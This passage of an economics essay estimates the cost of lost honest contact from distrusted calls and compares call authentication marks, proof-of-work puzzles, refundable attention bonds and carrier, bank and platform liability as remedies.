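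The other main objection is that issuers would become gatekeepers. A government could refuse credentials to its opponents, and people without official proof of identity might be unable to get them. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers that use different methods, so that someone refused by one can try another. But a person with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts on a site that accepts them all. A site that wants to admit more honest strangers therefore has to accept some duplicate accounts, and it can limit the damage by setting a low message limit for each account.

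## What would reliable provenance be worth, and would charging for contact do as well?

Provenance, a verifiable record of where a call or file came from, is worth paying for only if it recovers more than it costs. Much of what it could recover is honest contact that people now miss, and official figures put no price on that. The annual cost of lost contact is the product of five numbers:

lost-contact cost = unknown calls × honest share × share missed × share never recovered × value per contact.

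A missed call counts as recovered if the receiver plays a voicemail, reads a text or answers a later attempt. The value is what the receiver and the caller would together have gained. The table gives rough figures for the United States, and its last column shows how far the middle estimate moves when only one input changes.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Cost if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
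| Unknown calls a year | 40 billion | 60 billion | 80 billion | $2.2–4.5 billion |
| Honest share | 10% | 20% | 40% | $1.7–6.7 billion |
| Share missed | 60% | 70% | 80% | $2.9–3.8 billion |
| Share never recovered | 10% | 20% | 40% | $1.7–6.7 billion |
| Value per contact | $0.50 | $2 | $10 | $0.8–16.8 billion |
| **Cost a year** | **$0.12 billion** | **$3.4 billion** | **$102 billion** | |

Some of these inputs have evidence behind them. In Pew's survey, 81 per cent of Americans said they generally don't answer unknown numbers, and about a sixth of those people ignore voicemail too. Huxiu's writer found that 17 per cent of his unknown calls were honest and wanted. Nobody counts all unknown calls, so the first row is estimated as the number of robocalls, minus an allowance for those from saved numbers, plus calls dialled by hand.

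The value per contact matters most and has the least evidence. The high figure comes from the earlier example, in which an honest call brought $5 to each side, and the other two are guesses. Researchers could make better estimates for particular kinds of call. Phone reminders raised attendance at medical appointments by 12.5 percentage points in the trials that Gurol-Urganci and colleagues reviewed, so if a missed appointment costs the clinic and the patient $100 between them, a reminder is worth $12.50. A courier's call about a parcel at the door may be worth a few cents. Rare calls can also raise the average substantially. If one lost call in 100,000 was worth $50,000, it adds 50 cents.

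The total is unlikely to be near either extreme, because all five inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. In the high case, each American would lose 30 wanted calls a year for good, worth $300. In the middle case, each person misses about two honest calls a month and loses about five a year for good. That fits reasonably well with a 2021 First Orion survey, cited by the FCC, in which 78 per cent of people had missed an important call in the previous month because they didn't answer an unidentified number. First Orion sells call branding, so its figure may be high.

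The middle estimate may also be too high because people miss some calls when they are busy. If they would miss 30 per cent of unknown calls anyway, distrust accounts for only 40 of the 70 percentage points, and the cost falls to $1.9 billion. But the formula leaves out texts, emails and job applications, as well as calls that honest callers have given up making.

### Thirteen cents a call

A simpler check, with fewer guesses, is to compare the cost of distrust with the nuisance of scam robocalls. The FCC valued that nuisance at $3 billion a year, at ten cents a call. According to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received 52.5 Billion Robocalls in 2025* (2026), 13.3 billion of that year's robocalls were notifications and 9.4 billion were payment reminders, together 43 per cent of the total. Distrust would cost as much as the nuisance if it caused an average loss of 13 cents on each of these 22.7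 billion calls.

That average covers all of these calls, including the ones people answered. If people lose 14 per cent of them for good, as in the middle case, each lost call would have to be worth about 94 cents. This seems plausible for a pharmacy's message about a prescription, but less so for a debt collector's third reminder. Many people also have their pharmacy's number saved. If only half of the 22.7 billion calls were both wanted and from unfamiliar numbers, the average loss on those would have to be 26 cents. We can't conclude from this that the two costs are equal, but a fairly small loss per call would add up to as much as the nuisance the FCC counted.

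YouMail's total hardly changed in 2025, but notifications fell by 13.5 per cent and payment reminders by 19.6 per cent, while telemarketing and scam calls rose by 15.4 per cent. Reminders and notices therefore fell from about half of all robocalls to 43 per cent. This shift is consistent with unravelling, although many companies may simply have moved their reminders to texts and apps. The total has since dropped to 48.7 billion calls in the 12 months to June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). At that volume and with the same mix, the break-even loss would be 14 cents.

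### What a perfect mark would restore

In the earlier example of a bad month, a receiver gets 10 honest calls and 120 bad ones and does best to refuse them all. Each honest call would bring the receiver $4.90 after the cost of attention, and each bad one would cost 60 cents. If every honest call came with a mark that proved who was calling, and no bad call had one, the receiver would answer the ten marked calls and gain $49. The callers would gain $50, so the mark would be worth $99 a month to the two sides together.

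Real marks leak. If a share s of honest calls and a share x of bad calls have the mark, answering the marked calls pays when

10s × $4.90 > 120x × $0.60,

which simplifies to x < 0.68s. When all honest callers have the mark, s is 1 and the mark stays useful until 68 per cent of bad calls have it too. When only half of the honest callers have it, the limit is 34 per cent.

| Share of bad calls with the mark | Receiver's gain if all honest calls have it | Receiver's gain if half do |
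|---|---|---|
| 0% | $49 | $24.50 |
| 10% | $42 | $17 |
| 34% | $25 | $0 |
| 50% | $13 | $0 (refuses every call) |
| 68% | $0 | $0 (refuses every call) |

The mark thus has to be about one and a half times as common among honest calls as among bad ones. This standard is low, but American call signatures may not meet it. About 55 per cent of all calls arrived signed in August 2026. If the same share of honest calls had an A or B attestation, the signatures would meet the standard only if no more than 37 per cent of bad calls had one. The American Bankers Association examined calls that faked well-known companies' numbers and found an A or B on more than half of them. Those calls may not be typical of bad calls, but a receiver who faced them in this example would be right to ignore an A or B.

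The number of bad calls that carry the mark depends on what a mark costs a swindler and how soon the issuer revokes it. Suppose a mark costs $1,000 and a swindler makes 50 cents from each answered call. If the issuer revokes the mark after 1,000 answered calls, the swindler loses $500. If the issuer revokes it after 10,000, the swindler makes $4,000. A clinic that keeps its mark for 100,000 calls pays one cent per call. If the issuer can tell honest callers from swindlers, quick revocation therefore separates them better than a high price does.

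### Honest callers without the mark

In the bad month, an honest caller without the mark loses nothing when others get it, because the receiver was already refusing everyone. That caller does have something to lose where people still answer. With only 40 bad calls, the receiver answers everyone and gains $25, and the ten honest callers together gain $50, for a total of $75.

Suppose six of the ten honest callers then get the mark. The other four now arrive among 40 bad calls, and the receiver refuses the whole group because answering it would lose $4.40. The receiver's gain rises to $29.40, but the four unmarked callers lose $20 between them, and the total drops to $59.40. The total exceeds its starting value only when eight of the ten honest callers have the mark, so a system that spreads slowly can do harm at first. That harm is probably small in the United States, where most people already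 refuse unknown calls, but it could be larger in India or China, where about a third of people in YouGov's survey said they often answer.

Sending unmarked calls to voicemail instead of blocking them would reduce the loss. If messages recovered 80 per cent of the value, the four callers would lose $4 in total instead of $20. ZipDX has made a similar proposal to the FCC, under which mobile customers could choose to send calls from phone companies with poor signing records straight to voicemail, where the caller can "leave a compelling message".

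These examples assume that people answer every call they ought to, but actual behaviour would probably change less. The FCC quotes a claim by TransUnion that customers are up to 105 per cent more likely to answer a branded call. An increase of that size would raise the share who answer from Pew's 19 per cent to 39 per cent and cut missed calls by a quarter. In a TNS survey also quoted by the FCC, 73 per cent said they would answer if they saw the caller's name, which would cut missed calls by two thirds. Applied to the middle estimate of lost contact, these reductions would recover between $0.8 billion and $2.2 billion a year if every honest caller had a reliable mark. Both companies sell branded calling, so the lower figure is safer.

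### What has to come off the total

With 12 billion honest calls a year in the middle case, recovering $0.8–2.2 billion works out to 7 to 19 cents per honest call. Marking is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Businesses already complain about the price of commercial branded calling, according to *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice*. A hospital would pay 10 cents to reach a patient about a test result, but a school that sends thousands of snow-day notices might not.

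The FCC has not estimated the benefits or costs of sending verified caller names. In its October 2025 proposal on callers' names, it says the technical standards already exist, expects phone companies to send verified names when the benefits to them exceed the costs, and asks the industry for estimates. Companies that decide this way will send verified names with too few calls. A phone company doesn't share in the benefit a patient gets from hearing about an appointment, so it won't spend money to provide that benefit unless the hospital pays.

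In May 2026 the FCC named "greater consumer willingness to answer legitimate calls" as a long-term benefit of stricter authentication, and asked how to measure it. It gives two very different figures for the harm from illegal calls. People reported losing $948 million to phone fraud in 2024. In a survey by Hiya, 15 per cent said they had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, $682 on average, which would come to roughly $27 billion across all American adults. A rule that prevented a tenth of these losses would save either $95 million or $2.7 billion a year, so the choice of figure could decide whether an expensive rule passes.

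The commission expects little cost for companies that already do the checks. It accepts that phone companies may lose revenue as illegal calls disappear, but believes they will recover it when people trust the phone again and call more. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but it is much less likely for a small carrier that depends on revenue from robocalls, which gives that carrier a good reason to resist.

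Someone also has to protect the signing keys. A thief who steals a clinic's key can call as the clinic, and with AI agents he can do it thousands of times a day. If his calls push the share of marked calls that are bad above the limit, receivers go back to refusing everyone, including honest callers. Revoking the key stops him, but the clinic can't make marked calls until it gets a new one. American phone companies' certificates expire and must be renewed, which limits how long a stolen one is useful but adds work for honest companies.

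Some callers would lose their anonymity. The FCC asks whether people should have to show government identification before their names appear on other people's screens, and what should happen to children on a family's phone plan, people who ring a crisis line, and anyone who hides their number by dialling *67. The industry's standard bars phone companies from passing on the name of a caller who has asked for privacy. A mark that verified callers without naming them could help some of these people. A hospital, for example, could prove that it is a hospital without telling the patient's family which department is calling. The mark would help less with private callers, because a swindler could also be a "verified person".

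Whoever issues the marks decides who can have one. In the American system, an industry body sets the rules, one company applies them, and 11 approved authorities issue the certificates. Telephone relay services for deaf people have had trouble qualifying. One provider, Hamilton Relay, told the FCC that it can't get the token it needs to sign calls. The rules require paperwork that phone companies have, but Hamilton lacks it because a public fund, not the callers, pays for relay calls. The FCC asked whether it should give every relay call A-level attestation, and whether criminals would exploit that. They might well, as they exploited relay services in the 2000s.

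Exclusion becomes more serious if phone companies must block unsigned calls, as the FCC has proposed. An unsigned call today may end up in voicemail, but under that rule it would not arrive at all. Governments can also use this power for purposes other than stopping robocalls. The FCC's November vote against Chinese telecom firms, which Phillips reports, was meant to prevent espionage as well as robocalls. That may be justified, but a government could use the same power against a phone company whose customers it dislikes.

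### Postage paid in computing time

Charging for contact avoids some of these problems because senders who pay don't have to identify themselves. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making senders spend computing time on each message. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the date, so a solution can't be reused for another recipient. The puzzle takes a while to solve, but the recipient's computer can check the answer at once.

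If each email requires a puzzle that takes a computer ten seconds to solve, someone who sends 20 emails a day will hardly notice. A spammer with one computer can send only 8,640 a day, and would need almost four months to send a million. But a charity with one computer and 100,000 subscribers would need more than 11 days to send its newsletter. Dwork and Naor foresaw this problem and suggested a secret shortcut, which an authority could use to send approved bulk mail with little computation. The scheme would then again need an issuer to decide which senders are acceptable.

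In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable and, separately, to hold back spammers who stole computing time from other people's machines. The answers were similar, and records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop many honest people from sending their usual email. If the puzzle takes ten seconds, a criminal who controls 10,000 hijacked computers can send 86 million messages a day, and the computers' owners pay for the electricity.

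AI agents make the problem worse for calls, because a swindler with an agent can buy computing power cheaply. If he makes 50 cents from each answered call and one person in ten answers, he earns 5 cents per call. Dialling costs him half a cent, so a puzzle would have to cost him 4.5 cents to wipe out his profit. If a processor rents for 4 cents an hour, the puzzle would have to take more than an hour. An honest person with an old phone might need all day to make one call.

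### Why a flat price removes the wrong callers

A money charge is less wasteful than a puzzle because somebody receives the money, but separating honest callers from dishonest ones is just as difficult with a charge. The table shows the highest charge per call that four callers could afford if 19 per cent of people answered. It uses the earlier dialling costs of 6 cents by hand and half a cent with an AI agent, and ignores the cost of conversation.

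| Caller | Gain from each answered call | Highest charge per call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with a routine reminder, dialling by hand | $0.50 | 3.5 cents |
| Swindler with an AI agent, small takings | $0.50 | 9 cents |
| Tradesman returning an enquiry by hand | $5 | 89 cents |
| Fraudster with an AI agent, large takings | $5 | 94.5 cents |

A charge of 10 cents a call would stop small swindlers, but it would stop routine reminders first. Fraudsters with large takings would just pay it, because a flat charge deters only callers who make little from each call, and the most harmful frauds often make the most. The charge would work much better against nuisance calls, because a telemarketer who earns a cent or two from each call can't afford it.

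Rao and Reiley contrast the United States, where sending texts was relatively expensive and text spam was rare, with China, where texts were cheap and spam was common. This is some evidence that even a few cents deters bulk advertising, but it is only one comparison, and the two countries also differ in their laws and in how their phone companies filter messages. Cheap texts also help Chinese hospitals and couriers reach people who refuse unknown calls.

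If a criminal hijacks a clinic's account, the clinic pays the charge. At 10 cents a call, 20,000 fraudulent calls would cost it $2,000. A daily spending limit would reduce that loss and reveal the theft sooner, which a ten-second puzzle running on a stranger's computer doesn't do.

### Bonds that honest senders get back

Loder and colleagues proposed a charge that would fall mostly on unwelcome senders. Under their attention bond, the receiver names a sum that any unknown sender must put at risk. After reading the message or taking the call, the receiver either gives the money back or keeps it.

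In the bad month, a $1 bond would turn each bad call from a 60-cent loss for the receiver into a 40-cent gain, so the receiver would be happy to answer every call. A swindler who makes 50 cents from each answered call would lose money if more than half the people he reached kept the bond. A clinic that gets back 19 of every 20 bonds would pay an average of 5 cents per call, which would be worthwhile even for a reminder worth 50 cents, because people would now pick up.

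A bond can also compensate the receiver for an unwanted call, which proof of origin can't. A salesman who earns $3 from a call that causes $1 of annoyance may be honest about who he is, but the receiver will still ignore him. If he puts up $1.50 and the receiver keeps it, both are better off. This is why Loder and colleagues argue that bonds can, in limited cases, do better than a perfect filter.

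Bonds could also restore some of the information that cover letters have lost. In the earlier example, an application was worth $3 to both a capable programmer and an incapable one, so a flat fee would affect both equally. Suppose instead that each applicant puts up $4 and the employer returns it to anyone who seems able to do the work. If the capable programmer gets it back nine times in ten, applying costs her an average of 40 cents. If the incapable one gets it back only twice in ten, applying costs him an average of $3.20, which is more than the application is worth to him. This depends on the employer judging fairly, even though it makes money from each bond it keeps.

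The main weakness of bonds is that receivers are tempted to keep them. A receiver who keeps every bond earns a dollar a call, and some people would publish phone numbers just to collect from honest callers. Callers would learn to avoid numbers that never refund, but a hospital can't stop calling a patient who keeps its money. A neutral company could settle disputes, though reviewing a call might cost more than the $1 at stake.

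Refundable deposits are harder on poor senders than on rich ones. A hospital that calls 3,000 patients a day and waits a week to get back a $1 deposit on each call needs $21,000. At 10 per cent interest, that costs $2,100 a year, or about a fifth of a cent per call. A jobseeker who sends 100 applications with a $4 deposit on each needs $400, which she may not have. Letting everyone send a few messages free would help her, but a swindler could open thousands of accounts to get more free messages, so the scheme would still need personhood credentials.

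Senders could weaken bonds by using AI agents. An agent that costs a few cents a minute can chat pleasantly until the listener agrees to a refund, and can learn which people always give the money back. Receivers could use their own agents, at a similar price, to answer unknown calls and decide whether to refund the bond. How well bonds worked would then depend on whose agent had better judgment.

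*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to published claims. A writer stakes a "veracity bond" on an article, and anyone who thinks it is false can challenge it by staking the same amount. An odd-numbered jury, whose members also put up deposits, decides the dispute. The winner and the jurors share the loser's money. If no challenge succeeds, the writer gets the bond back, so an honest writer mainly loses the use of the money for a time.

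Suppose the bond is $100, the winner receives $80 of the loser's stake and the jury is right nine times in ten. An honest writer who is challenged gains $62 on average, and a liar loses $82. The bond will deter a liar who makes $5 from an article only if the chance of a challenge is above 6 per cent. That seems achievable for a famous person's claim about a public event, but not for one of a million posts about a local shop.

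The scheme has not been tried at scale, and it could cause the same problems that the tenant with the photographs faced. Barbosa and colleagues expect content with larger bonds to get more prominence, which favours people with money whether or not they are right. A witness who films a killing may have no money to stake and good reason to avoid the identity verification that the scheme requires of all participants. Juries would also struggle with claims that nobody can yet check.

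### Making carriers, banks and platforms pay

Liability makes a company that could have stopped the harm pay. The FCC has proposed a standard fine of $2,500 for each call that results from a phone company's failure to check the company that passed it the call. In the example, a bad call costs the receiver 60 cents, so the fine is about 4,200 times the harm, which is proportionate if regulators punish one bad call in 4,200.

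Even a proportionate fine can shut out honest callers. Suppose a phone company earns a tenth of a cent per call, and a new customer makes 100 calls, one of them bad. The company earns 10 cents and expects to pay 60 cents in fines, so it refuses the customer. The other 99 calls would have been worth $990 to the callers and the people they called. The fine makes the company bear the harm from the bad call, but the company gets almost none of the benefit from the good ones, so liability can shift blanket distrust from the receiver to the network. The company could instead charge the customer an extra half a cent per call, which most honest callers would willingly pay, but to set that charge it has to know how risky the customer is, and a new customer has no record.

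Liability has advantages over charging the sender. A phone company that is fined for bad calls has a reason to notice when a clinic that usually makes 200 calls a day suddenly makes 20,000, which is a sign of a hijacked account. Poor callers don't have to put up a deposit. Cheap AI labour also doesn't help a swindler much, because the company's expected fine rises with every call.

Making banks repay victims works differently, by reducing what people lose when they answer a bad call. Suppose the 50-cent average loss from a bad call is all stolen money and the bank returns 70 per cent of it. The receiver then loses 15 cents per bad call, and answering everyone in the bad month leaves them $19 better off instead of $23 worse off. Honest callers gain $50 and the bank pays $42, so the three together are $27 better off than if the receiver had refused every call. But people who expect a refund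 may take less care, and banks may add more checks, as British banks have.

Several governments have begun to make companies share the losses from fraud. Since December 2024, a bank in Singapore has had to bear a customer's phishing loss if it neglected certain duties to prevent phishing, and a phone company bears the loss if only the phone company was at fault. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that online platforms should repay banks for some frauds if the platforms left fraudulent content up after being told about it. A platform that earns $20 from a small advertiser but could owe $5,000 for a fraud gains by removing the advertisement whenever it thinks a complaint has more than a 0.4 per cent chance of being true. A competitor could therefore get an honest shop's advertisement removed with one false complaint.

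Companies would be more careful about this if they also had to pay for wrongly refusing honest contact, as NatWest had to compensate Mrs K for its poor service. The payment could be small. In the example of the customer with 100 calls, one cent for each of the 99 honest calls would total 99 cents, more than the 50 cents the phone company saves by refusing them.
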